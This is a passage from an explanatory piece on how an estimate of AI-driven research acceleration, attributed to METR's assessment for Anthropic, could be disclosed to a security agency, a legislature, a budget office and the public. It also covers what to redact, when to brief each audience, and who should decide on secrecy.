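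| Budget office | Which years' forecasts to change | Likely dates and prices for new abilities, and planned computing power | Training methods and hacking results |
| The public | What to study, whom to hire and how to vote | The estimate, its range, what it covers and who checked it | Training methods and anything that would help an attacker |

The security agency needs the most detail because it may have only half as long to prepare as it expected. It has to know whether something, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, will soon slow the research. To judge that, it would need evidence like the redacted reasons METR gave for finding no obvious bottleneck.

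A legislature has hundreds of members and many staff, so it cannot keep the full evidence secret for long. A small committee could examine it in private and tell the other members whether the public summary was fair. The wording of that summary would matter, because a legislator who read only "less than two" in the public version of Anthropic's August report could easily have put off regulating until after the next election.

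The value of a more precise figure to the budget office depends on the decision. Suppose the office had expected AI to be able to do most payroll and accounting work in 24 months. If progress is twice as fast, that becomes 12 months, and METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast gives 8 to 18 months. A tax that takes two years to design would be late in every case, so the office should advise starting now and does not need a better estimate. For an annual budget, the difference between 8 and 18 months could determine which year's forecast has to change, so more evidence would be useful.

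The office also has to consider how typical the company is. METR's comparison across all developers gave an acceleration of only 1.4, which would put the date about 17 months away. Firms would then need time to adopt the technology, so tax revenue would change later still. The developer could help by publishing the model's expected prices and planned sale date, without revealing anything about how the model works.

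The public needs only a few sentences, provided they include the limits of the finding. A more useful summary than AP's would give the range, explain that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks and not to the economy, and state how much of the evidence was secret and whether a second team had seen it. METR had already published most of this, so a better summary would not have required Anthropic to reveal any more secrets.

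The security agency should hear first if it has protective work to do. The budget office can usually wait until the public announcement, which avoids giving its staff information they could trade on. A legislative committee might need a private briefing earlier, but the briefing should come with a fixed publication date so that it does not replace telling everyone else.

Someone also has to decide what stays secret. Anthropic made that decision for METR's assessment, while in the cryptography case the companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. In both cases, the people deciding had their own reasons for secrecy. An independent reviewer with access to the full report could judge whether each redaction was necessary and decide how long it should last, perhaps six months for a training method that competitors are likely to discover by then, and longer for a weakness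 in equipment that hospitals still use.
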